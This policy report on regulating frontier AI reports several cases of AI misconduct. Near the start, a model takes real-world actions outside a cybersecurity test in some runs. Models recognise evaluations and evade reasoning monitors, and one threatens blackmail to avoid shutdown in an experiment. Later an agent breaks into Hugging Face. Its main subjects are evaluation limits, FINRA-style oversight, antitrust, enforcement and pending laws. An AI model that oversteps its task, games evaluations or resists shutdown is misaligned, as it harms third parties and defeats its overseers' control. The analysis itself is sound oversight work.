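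Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test frontier models under voluntary agreements. The American body, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 for access to major new models before and after release. The agreements give neither body the power to block a release. Both are public institutions that don't rely on developers for business, though they still need developers' cooperation.

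Testing can cause harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes how the British institute asked Claude Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as was standard practice there at the time, and the test ran without the safeguards Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute itself made the incident public and no longer allows internet access as standard. A board that ordered such tests would also need someone to check the testers' precautions.

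### Why test results are hard to rely on

Tests go out of date quickly. By the time Jurkovic and colleagues published their review on 20 October, Anthropic had finished training at least one model newer than those the August report mainly covered. The November assessment took 11 weeks, more than twice the 30 days that a regulator would get under one proposal. METR (2026) concluded in its June progress report that, for misalignment, assessing a whole company at regular intervals looks much more promising than assessing a single model at its release.

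The model that people use may also differ from the one that evaluators tested. After testing, a developer can retrain the model, connect it to new tools or loosen a filter. Evaluators often switch safeguards off to see what a model can do without them, so their results may overstate the danger to the public and provide little evidence of whether the safeguards work.

Small choices in a test's design also affect its result. *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, by Ryan, reports Anthropic's warning that the order of the answers in a multiple-choice question can change scores. A model may also handle the first message of a conversation well but go wrong by the fifth.

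Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. A model that behaves better when it thinks it is being tested will look safer than it is. TheZvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, and that the new model was also better in some tests at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. When the British institute replayed its cybersecurity scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but also said more often that they were being tested, so they may have become either safer or better at recognising the test.

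Tests can exaggerate danger too. In 2025 the British institute criticised many studies of scheming, in which a model secretly works against its users or developer, for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* gives the example of an Anthropic experiment in which a model threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and kept closing off the model's other options. They defended this as a way to find out what models can do, which is fair, but the experiment is poor evidence of how often a model would blackmail someone in ordinary use.

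### What kind of ruling this evidence can support

Passing a test of ability is usually stronger evidence than failing one. A model that breaks into a well-defended network has shown that it can, but a model that fails may have had too little time or may have held back.

In the British test, Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% of runs. If runs are independent, an evaluator who tried only five with such a model would see nothing wrong about 31% of the time. Even 43 runs without a problem would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true rate of almost 7%, which would be far too high for an agent that carries out millions of similar tasks.

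The evidence a board needs should therefore depend on the decision. A reasonable doubt is enough to order more tests, since these take some of the developer's time and money and could settle the question. A demonstrated flaw, such as the vulnerabilities METR found in Anthropic's monitoring, justifies an order to fix it. Delaying a release needs evidence of a serious danger, and the board should set a date to review the delay. A permanent ban is much harder to justify from tests, because they cover one version of a model and the developer may be able to make it safer.

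The burden of proof can decide a close case. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up was close to the company's own threshold, with a wide margin of error. A board that had to prove Anthropic had crossed the threshold before ordering stronger security would probably have failed, but the order would have stood if Anthropic had to prove that it had not. Putting the burden on the developer suits precautions that it can later undo. However, the same rule would let a board ban almost any model, because nobody can currently prove that a frontier model is safe.

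In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues proposed grading audits by four "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing*. The lowest is a time-limited audit of particular systems, and the highest involves continuous checks designed to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditor. With these grades, a board would know how far to trust a clean result. It could accept a basic audit for a small update to an existing model and demand a stricter one before a developer handed much of its research over to AI. The developer would still have to give the auditors access, and the stricter grades would require that access all year round.

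## An industry-funded regulator under government supervision

A US brokerage firm must show FINRA's examiners its records to deal with the public. Its staff must hand over documents and answer questions, and FINRA can bar from the industry anyone who refuses. The evaluators inside Anthropic have no such power over the company. Brokers fund FINRA, so it costs taxpayers nothing. In 2026 this combination of compulsory powers and industry funding appealed to several AI executives and to parts of the Trump administration.

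### How FINRA works

FINRA, which answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), has about 3,200 member firms with some 630,000 registered staff, according to FINRA's *2025 Annual Financial Report* (2026). Each firm pays fees based on its revenue, trading volume and number of registered staff, plus charges for services such as qualification exams. Losing a disciplinary case does not change the fees a firm owes. FINRA must file any fee change with the SEC, which publishes it for comment.

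FINRA's board includes brokers and members of the public, and the public governors must outnumber the industry ones, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* points out. Brokers can also influence FINRA by sitting on its advisory committees, commenting on draft rules and serving as judges in some disciplinary cases.

Most new FINRA rules need the SEC's approval, and the SEC can rewrite the rules itself. When FINRA's staff accuse a broker of misconduct, a hearing panel decides the case. The broker can appeal to a second body within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The heaviest penalty for a firm is expulsion, which ends its business with the public.

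FINRA's *2026 Annual Budget Summary* (2026) plans for $1,224 million in operating expenses and $1,623 million in operating revenue. Regulatory fees supply $1,089 million of the revenue, an average of about $340,000 per firm, though large firms pay far more than small ones. FINRA tries to keep at least a year's spending in reserve, using money that originally came from selling the Nasdaq stock exchange. It leaves fines out of its budget and does not let them affect staff pay, so its employees have no financial reason to punish brokers.

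An AI regulator would have far fewer members. If it cost $300 million a year and five developers split the bill equally, each would pay $60 million, which a frontier developer can afford. But five companies can agree on what to ask of their regulator much more easily than 3,200 can.

### FINRA's record

The table's figures for 2020 to 2024 come from FINRA's *Key Statistics*, and those for 2025 come from its annual report and its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. The fines for the earlier years include profits that FINRA ordered brokers to give up.

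| Year | Firms expelled | People barred | Fines ($ million) | Repayments to customers ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2 | 246 | 60.7 | 25.2 |
| 2021 | 1 | 269 | 97.9 | 47.0 |
| 2022 | 7 | 227 | 64.4 | 26.2 |
| 2023 | 5 | 178 | 103.2 | 7.5 |
| 2024 | 4 | 182 | 75.6 | 24.0 |
| 2025 | 1 | 187 | 74.2 | 17.1 |

FINRA mostly uses its strongest power, exclusion from the securities industry, against individuals. It bars about 200 people a year but rarely expels a firm. An AI regulator, by contrast, would mostly make decisions about whole companies and their products.

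FINRA's 2025 accounts include $150 million in fee rebates to members, about twice what it fined them. It gave the rebates because heavy trading had brought in more fees than it needed. Still, FINRA could have spent the surplus on more inspections, and a tax-funded regulator would probably have had to return it to the public.

Outside counts suggest that enforcement is shrinking. The law firm Eversheds Sutherland counted 431 disciplinary actions in 2025, 22% fewer than in 2024. InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026) reported that the number had fallen steadily for a decade. Eversheds Sutherland also found that total monetary sanctions rose 77% to $154 million. PLANADVISER's *FINRA Had Fewer Cases, More Settlement Money in 2025* attributed the rise mainly to one very large penalty, without which fines would have fallen 15%.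 The law firm's totals don't match FINRA's, so the trends are more useful than the amounts.

Fewer cases could mean that brokers behave better or that FINRA has become more lenient. FINRA has also expanded a programme that lets firms fix some problems informally, which would by itself reduce the number of cases. Telling these explanations apart would require rechecks like those in Gujarat, with a second team re-examining a random sample of firms.

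Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay a multimillion-dollar fine now and then than to comply (Kahn 2026, *A FINRA for AI?*). FINRA also has the power to label high-risk firms "restricted". It gave the label to no firms in the first year, although SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that it thought deserved it (Kahn 2026). SLCG advises law firms that bring securities cases, so it has some interest in finding bad brokers, but it relied on public records that others can check.

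Bennett's complaint is the more worrying one for AI. A frontier developer with billions in revenue could treat almost any fine on FINRA's scale as a cost of doing business, so the regulator would need the power to delay or stop a release. FINRA offers little guidance on this because it mainly licenses sellers and punishes them after violations. The Next Web's *Every binding AI review Washington has proposed has come back voluntary* cites Politico's observation that FINRA has little involvement in approving new investment products.

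### Hassabis's proposal of July 2026

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wants a standards body to test frontier AI products before they go on sale. In an essay published on 14 July, he proposed that the United States set up this body under federal oversight, with most of its funding coming from industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to download. He told Axios that independent members should hold a majority and that he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year.

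The standards body would first decide which models count as frontier models, using benchmark tests that it would update regularly. Smaller models from startups or universities would be exempt. A model above the threshold would be covered regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer published it openly.

Developers would at first share these models voluntarily, "up to 30 days before release". The body would test whether a model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and whether it tried to deceive people or bypass its safeguards. US national laboratories would help with tests related to national security. Once the process had proved "effective and robust", passing it would become a condition of releasing a frontier model in the United States.

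Hassabis expects the developers to help write the first tests. The body would later write its own and keep them secret, because a developer that knows the questions can train a model to answer them without making it any safer. Writing its own tests would also make the body less reliant on the companies' expertise, but it would need to replace the tests often because a developer could learn something from each round.

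If the danger became serious enough, the standards body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. This is the most ambitious power Hassabis proposes in the essay, and the one he explains least. He does not say who would declare a slowdown, how long it could last or what would happen to a company that did not slow down.

Nobody is specifically responsible, either, for deciding when the tests are good enough to make voluntary review compulsory. Developers that help write the tests could keep finding reasons to wait. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, told Kahn that he understood the practical case for starting voluntarily but wanted a "clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. A date in the law would provide one. For example, review could become compulsory after two years unless the supervising agency published reasons for a delay.

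Even the compulsory version would apply only to release. A developer whose model failed the test could still use it internally, where it might speed up the training of the next model. Kahn also raises the case of a government that builds a powerful model for its own military and has no interest in selling it to Americans.

### The White House plan

The administration had already considered stricter review. In May, Trump scrapped an executive order on its planned signing day, after a call from David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises the president on technology. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reported that the decision upset the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who feared that AI-led cyberattacks could severely disrupt banks. The order Trump signed in June set up a voluntary arrangement. According to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*,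 developers could give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received them.

Three days after Hassabis's essay, Bloomberg's Eastland and Cook reported that Bessent had helped develop a plan for an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC. White House chief of staff Susie Wiles was reviewing it. Companies wanted more predictable treatment after the export order that forced Anthropic to disable two models in June, and banks wanted protection from cyberattacks. The plan left open how the regulator would get its money, what tests it would run and what the SEC would do.

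Kahn explains that the SEC was chosen to supervise AI because it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory power to delegate authority to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. But the statute concerns securities firms and does not oblige AI developers to join such an organisation. An executive order can direct federal agencies, but cannot by itself impose that duty on private companies. The plan could have started a voluntary scheme quickly, but a compulsory one would have needed legislation from Congress.

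The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported in late August that a draft executive order for the regulator had circulated inside the administration before losing momentum. Mark Zuckerberg had discussed the idea with Trump that month. A White House official told Politico that Zuckerberg opposed it, while another person said he had asked only that any appointees share Trump's light-touch approach. The Next Web quotes Zuckerberg's public argument that delaying a release by even a month would "add significant risk to American leadership" over China, and notes that no public analysis has compared the harms of a month's delay with its benefits.

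According to Kahn, Sacks saw merit in the FINRA idea in July. By August, Sacks was comparing it to a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices where drivers wait for licences. He preferred something like the Motion Picture Association, whose voluntary film ratings helped prevent government censorship. These ratings have force largely because most American cinemas observe them. An AI version would need cloud companies or large customers to refuse unrated models, but some of the largest cloud companies develop frontier models themselves.

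By October the administration was considering a looser arrangement. Scott Kupor, vice chair of the White House's AI task force, suggested that outside auditors could report to companies' boards while officials kept the power to check compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic went ahead without the government. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of the year or early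 in 2027.

According to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese account of that report, the White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got further involved. The Authority would support outside testing of models before release and set rules for reporting safety incidents. It would also certify auditors and spell out how developers should keep promises they had already made.

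The working group had not settled whether the Authority should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already does some of this testing, but some members doubted it had the resources to keep up.

The names under discussion show how few people are qualified for such a body. Candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, whose organisation METR evaluates Anthropic, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation and was once a trustee of Anthropic's trust. Both have rare expertise, but each would need to give up a post or stay out of some decisions. The group had reportedly not yet approached everyone on its list.

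The companies have taken FINRA as their model, but the plan leaves out most of what gives FINRA its authority.

| Part | FINRA | Standards Authority, as reported in September |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most firms that deal with the public | Undecided, with no law to compel it |
| Money | Fees from members, with changes filed at the SEC | Not announced |
| Board | More public governors than industry ones | No rule announced |
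| Rules | The SEC approves them and can rewrite them | The Authority would set its own |
| Inspection | Examiners can demand records and testimony | Possible testing, with no reported right of access |
| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Not set out |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then a federal court | None announced |

An expelled broker loses its business, whereas a developer that left the Authority would lose some goodwill and could still release its next model on schedule. Stan (2026) notes in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that the reports did not set out any enforcement powers. Like Meta's Oversight Board, the Authority would depend on a company's promise, in this case from three companies.

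An industry-funded regulator could still make incidents easier to compare by giving developers, who now describe them in their own ways, a shared format. Certification could also give auditors common rules on conflicts of interest. A legislature could later make the standards compulsory. David Robinson, who recently left a leading role on OpenAI's safety team, told the Los Angeles Times (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*, 2026) that self-policing was "no substitute for hard law" and that the time between model generations was now "measured in weeks". At that pace, even a one-year voluntary period could cover several generations.

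The Authority was probably still only a plan in early December. An unreliable website reported in October that it had launched, but no established news outlet had confirmed this by early December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, which covers a White House meeting on 3 December with the three companies and others, lists deadlines under the separate, voluntary White House Accord but does not mention the Authority.

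### Five questions from the Council on Foreign Relations

In July three specialists, two of them former senior AI officials at US agencies, set out five problems that a FINRA-style body would have to solve. They still thought a body reporting to the SEC could be a reasonable answer.

Industry funding may compromise a regulator's independence. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations compares it to credit ratings paid for by the borrower, where the evidence suggests a modest bias. A public majority on the board helps, but the article warns of "composition drift", in which public members gradually acquire interests in the industry. It proposes letting developers pay for shared testing equipment, but using only neutral money for the standards that define "safe". This division is sensible because a biased definition would affect every later test. However, the neutral money has to come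 from taxpayers or donors, who may have their own views about which risks matter.

FINRA's examinations have never produced information with national security value, but an AI regulator's tests could. A finding that a model can break into power stations would be useful to anyone who wants to attack a power station. If intelligence agencies took control of such findings, the regulator might have to block a model without telling the public why, but if they stayed away, dangerous abilities could go unexamined. Under Hassabis's plan to use the national laboratories, people with security clearances would run the most sensitive tests, but the plan leaves open who could read the results.

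Foreign governments might not accept the verdict of an American body that American companies pay for. Kahn's partial answer is that many countries rely heavily on the FDA's decisions about medicines, and a strict AI regulator could acquire the same standing because foreign developers that wanted American customers would have to satisfy it. The Council's specialists also worried that people who fear for their jobs or privacy may not trust a regulator that tests only for cyberattacks and biological weapons, a concern the FDA comparison does not address.

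A law could solve the fourth problem, access, by giving the regulator the same right to records that FINRA has. A law could do less about the shortage of skilled people, although industry funding would help with pay, as it does at FINRA, which aims to match market rates.

Measurement may be the hardest problem, because there is no agreed way to test whether a frontier model is safe. FINRA's examiners can check a broker's accounts against rules that change slowly. An AI regulator would have to write the rules, invent the tests and judge the companies at the same time. It could publish the uncertainty in each result and test models again after release, but a company that narrowly failed would still have good grounds to dispute the decision.

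### A barrier to rivals?

Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American developers in September of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times reported that he accepted that AI needs rules but objected to who was writing them. AI Central's commentary *Incumbent Advantage* makes the same charge on grounds of cost, because the largest developers already have the safety teams, outside evaluators and board committees that the rules would require. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has also described the companies' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors.

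Hassabis's exemption for models below the frontier partly addresses this concern. A startup would face no tests until its model was among the most capable in the world, and few companies build such a model without a great deal of money. Fees could also rise with revenue, as FINRA's do, so that a small developer would pay little.

Open-source developers have a stronger case. A developer can fix a hosted model after release but cannot recall copies of a model published for download. A test that required developers to be able to fix their models after release would therefore exclude open models altogether. That might be right for a model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but the three companies that sell access to competing models should not make that decision.

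李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers were not expected to fall under the Authority's first assessments. The founders would therefore at first bear costs that their rivals escaped. Rivals would be at a disadvantage later if Congress turned the Authority's standards into law after the founders had written them alone. Giving outsiders seats before the first standards appear would address this better than promising to consult them afterwards.

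### Antitrust law

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrict trade. Companies can usually agree on technical standards, because common tests and reporting forms help customers compare products. An agreement to slow development is much riskier. If three competitors jointly delayed their next models, customers would have fewer products to choose from, which is close to what the law exists to prevent.

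A good motive may not protect AI developers from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The court held that an industry cannot defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful, and that such arguments belong in Congress. Developers who agreed to slow down because racing is dangerous would be making a very similar argument.

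Government supervision can give an industry-funded regulator some protection from antitrust suits. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their telephone connections to a Texas securities dealer and refused to tell him why. The Supreme Court let him sue under antitrust law, partly because the SEC had no power to review the exchange's action. Later courts have held that securities laws displace antitrust law in some areas that the SEC actively supervises.

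The Standards Authority would have no supervisor, so it would lack comparable protection. It could probably publish tests and certify auditors. It would face a serious antitrust risk if its members agreed on release dates or refused to supply computing power to a developer that had not joined. The slowdown in Hassabis's essay would be safest under a statute that expressly permitted it and left the decision to a public agency. Ferguson's doubts add to the risk for the companies, because the FTC is one of the two federal agencies that enforce antitrust law.

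### Can a private board block a model?

The US Constitution limits Congress's power to give public authority to private bodies. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers help set wages and hours that would bind their competitors. Four years later, it upheld a revised scheme in which producers proposed coal prices and a government commission approved, rejected or changed them. A private body can therefore assist an agency as long as the agency stays in charge. Courts disagree about how closely the agency must supervise the private body.

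*Alpine Securities v. FINRA* tested whether FINRA could expel a member firm before the SEC reviewed the decision. FINRA had accused Alpine, a Utah brokerage, of repeatedly breaking an order to stop mistreating its customers, and sought to expel it through a fast procedure. In November 2024 a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that expelling Alpine before SEC review was probably unconstitutional, because the firm could go out of business before any public official had looked at the case. The court let FINRA continue its proceedings but barred it from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the decision or the deadline to request a review had passed. One judge would have stopped the proceedings too. In June 2025 the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal.

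The ruling was preliminary and dealt only with expulsion, so it did not threaten FINRA's ordinary fines. It is directly relevant to an AI board because using the board's most valuable power would also do immediate harm to a company.

In 2020 Congress gave a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, power to write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under FTC supervision. A federal appeals court in New Orleans struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC could only check whether the Authority's rules were consistent with the statute. Within weeks, Congress let the FTC change the rules itself, much as the SEC can change FINRA's.

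That fixed the problem with the Authority's power to write rules, but the courts split over its power to enforce them. In 2024 the New Orleans court ruled that the FTC did not supervise the Authority's investigations and punishments enough, because it became involved only at the end. Appeals courts in Cincinnati and St Louis upheld the law. The Cincinnati judges reasoned that the Authority remained subordinate because the FTC could use its new power to require advance approval of enforcement, even if it had not yet done so. The courts disagreed about whether an agency must supervise each step or only have the power to.

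The Supreme Court let the Cincinnati ruling stand in June 2024 by declining to review it. A year later the Court set aside the New Orleans and St Louis rulings and told those courts to reconsider them in light of *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. In that case the Court had allowed a private company to help run the fund that subsidises telephone and internet services, because the company advised and the federal agency made the decisions.

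A board could be designed to satisfy even the stricter judges. Suppose a statute forbids the release of a frontier model without approval, and a private board finds that a new model can help amateurs attack hospitals. The board sends its test results and a proposed refusal to a federal agency, which has seven days to confirm, change or reject it. The developer can then go to court. The statute bars release in the meantime, so the private board never imposes a penalty alone.

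An order to withdraw a model that people already use is closer to Alpine's case. The developer would lose revenue at once, and so might thousands of businesses that rely on the model. The agency should confirm such an order before it takes effect or, in an emergency, issue the order itself.

This design works only if the agency can judge the board's evidence. Approving whatever the board sent would not be real supervision, and repeating every test would require the same scarce experts, which would remove much of the reason for having a private board. The SEC knows the brokerage business well enough to overrule FINRA. CAISI is the closest equivalent to the SEC for AI, and Kahn reported in July that its director had resigned after about three months.

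## How a binding decision is enforced

Even a lawful order to withdraw a model has no effect until someone takes the model offline. Suppose a board finds that users can easily trick a new model into planning cyberattacks, and orders the developer to withdraw it for 30 days. The developer could comply within hours, but it thinks the flaw is minor and might permanently lose customers to a rival.

### One order, seven means of enforcement

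| Means | Who can act | How fast | How the developer can resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public embarrassment | The board, the press, customers | Hours or days | Dispute the evidence and wait |
| Contract or trust | The other party, through a court | Weeks to years | Argue that the order goes beyond the agreement |
| Replacement of directors | Whoever elects most of them | Days to months | Contest the vote, rally the staff |
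| Law against deceiving consumers | The FTC, state attorneys general | Months to years | Argue that the promise was vague |
| Fines | A regulator or attorney general | Months to years | Appeal, or pay and carry on |
| Licence or market access | A regulator | At once, if the law already requires a licence | Sue, or sell elsewhere |
| Chips and cloud services | Governments, cloud companies | Hours for cloud services, months for chips | Switch supplier, own the data centres |

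The board can embarrass the developer quickly by publishing its finding. Meta's Oversight Board says the company has obeyed its rulings on posts although no law requires it to, but Meta loses almost no money by removing a post, while this developer could lose a month's income from its best model. Publishing the finding does the developer more harm when large customers act on it. A bank, for example, could stop using the model the same afternoon.

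A contract lets the board ask a judge to order the developer to keep its promise, and the judge can punish the developer for contempt if it refuses. But the 30 days may be over before the judge has heard both sides. The contract could instead make delay costly for the developer. For example, the developer could deposit $20 million in advance with an independent trustee, who would give the money to charity if the model was still online two days after the board's order. The developer would then have to go to court quickly to stop the payment.

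Replacing the directors is too clumsy a way to enforce a 30-day order, because the new directors would make their own decisions and employees might side with the old management.

The FTC can sue a company whose claims mislead consumers. If the developer had advertised that it obeys an independent board, refusing the board's order could make the advertisement deceptive. But the FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deception. It first obtains an order of its own, and can seek fines if the company later breaks it. Facebook settled with the FTC over its privacy promises in 2012, and in 2019 agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking the settlement. State attorneys general can often seek penalties sooner under their own laws. A developer could also avoid a deception claim by dropping the promise before it refused a board order.

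Delay hurts a developer that has no licence, because it earns nothing until the dispute ends, whereas a developer that faces a fine keeps earning while the lawyers argue. The United States has no licence for AI models. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* notes that Trump's executive order of June 2026 explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing. By contrast, Representative Pramila Jayapal wants every AI company to hold a federal charter, renewable every ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her framework, under which Congress itself would have to approve any company worth $1 billion or more. That would make the granting of charters political, and Congress could hardly administer a 30-day suspension.

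A cloud company could enforce the order by cutting off the computers that run the model. This works only on developers that rent their computers, and Google has its own data centres. A cloud company that owns a stake in a developer, as Amazon does in Anthropic, may also be reluctant to cut it off. Chip controls act more slowly. A ban on new chips may affect which models a developer can train next year, but it leaves existing chips running, so it would not take this model offline by Friday. Developers can also get around chip controls. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, the Commerce Department issued a rule on 16 November to address a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres.

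### When refusal pays

A company that thinks only about money will comply with an order when

p × (F + L) ≥ G

Here G is what the company gains by refusing, F is the fine, L is its other losses, such as lost customers, and p is the chance that someone catches and punishes the company. The left side is the average cost of refusing.

Fines can be small relative to a developer's revenue. New York's RAISE Act covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and caps the fine for a first violation at $1 million. A developer at that threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day, so the maximum first fine is less than 18 hours of its revenue.

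The Act does not punish companies for defying an outside board, but suppose a fine of that size applied to the hypothetical order. The developer takes in about $41 million in 30 days. If half of that comes from the withdrawn model, and half of the model's revenue is left after running costs, refusing gains the developer about $10 million. Anyone can see whether a chatbot is still online, so p may be close to 1. Even so, the developer would comply only if it expected to lose another $9 million or so by refusing. That is less than 2% of its annual revenue, so lost business from angry customers could matter much more than the fine.

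Violations that outsiders cannot see are harder to deter. If a developer that hides an incident has a one-in-ten chance of a $1 million fine, the fine costs it $100,000 on average, which is less than two hours of its revenue.

The table shows the largest fines a developer could face under several laws and bills for refusing to comply for 30 days. The fines are for one violation, and a developer a hundred times larger is assumed to have the same proportions.

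| | Developer with $500 million a year | Developer with $50 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from refusing | $10 million | $1 billion |
| RAISE Act, first violation | $1 million | $1 million |
| Federal draft of June 2026, $1 million a day | $30 million | $30 million |
| AI Kill Switch Act, $20 million a day | $600 million | $600 million |
| EU AI Act, 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | €15 million | $1.5 billion |

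A fixed fine large enough to deter the smaller developer would have little effect on the larger one. Only the European fine grows with revenue. An EU order would stop sales only in the EU, so a developer would gain less by refusing it than the table shows.

The formula leaves out some factors that would matter in practice. A fine is easier to pay after three years of appeals if the company's revenue has tripled in that time. Shareholders pay the company's fines, but an executive would serve a prison sentence personally. And a developer that believes the first company to reach some level of AI will dominate the world economy may estimate G to be so high that no fine could outweigh it. A regulator could stop such a developer only by making refusal impossible, through a licence or control of its computers.

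### State and European law in December 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. This could give an outside board some legal backing, because a developer that promised in its framework to obey the board's safety orders might break state law by refusing one. Anthropic supported the bill partly because it would make companies publicly accountable for their framework commitments. A developer can still change its framework, but it must publish and explain the change.

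New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers to publish frameworks and to report incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, November 2026). Repeat violations carry penalties of up to $3 million.

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and goes further in requiring evidence of compliance. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits raise the probability of detection (p in the formula), which may deter concealment more than a modest increase in fines would.

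None of the three laws requires a developer to get approval before releasing a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do had become law.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to a law that could carry out the invented order. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. It can demand documents and test a model itself. It can then require the developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's sale, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses faces the fine in the table, which it can challenge in the EU's courts.

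The process can be slow, because the Commission's AI Office may begin with a "structured dialogue" in which the developer can offer to fix the problem. A developer could also withdraw the model in Europe and keep selling it elsewhere, which would satisfy the law but do little about a cyberattack launched from another continent.

### Three proposals in Congress

No federal law lets an agency block a frontier model on safety grounds. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) compares three proposals that would let the government block dangerous models. Each would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and leave stronger state laws in place.

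Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. It would require developers to plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent reviews (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The original version would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" in these areas. Trahan's November revision would override only weaker state laws, but Obernolte, a Republican, had not agreed to the changes. The revised bill also sets no binding federal safety standards. A regulator could therefore have the power to block a model but no rule for deciding which models are too dangerous, and a developer could reasonably call the regulator's decision arbitrary.

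Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would require approval before an advanced model is released. If the act had been in force, the board might have raised its complaint before anyone depended on the hypothetical model.

The SAFE AI Act is still an outline. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties and a "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The act would also place government evaluators inside developers and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

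The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill it has not passed will have to start again. Democrats will then control both houses, but with 56 senators and at least 259 representatives they will be well short of the two-thirds needed to override a presidential veto.

A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. But the bill may not cover a breach like that one. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it applies only to systems that companies offer to others, and only to incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began inside a test and involved an unreleased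 model.

### Amodei's proposal for a power to block releases

Amodei's June essay came with a more detailed plan, Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), for an agency that could stop dangerous releases. The framework would cover developers that use more than 10²⁵ calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. These developers would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, and automated research that makes the other three worse. An independent evaluator would review their work and publish its own conclusions.

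The agency could act only if it found one of four violations:

- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The evaluator has a conflict of interest or lacks the necessary skills.
- The evaluator did not get enough time or access.
- The developer's assessment or the evaluator's found that the models, even with their safeguards, pose a significant risk of catastrophe.

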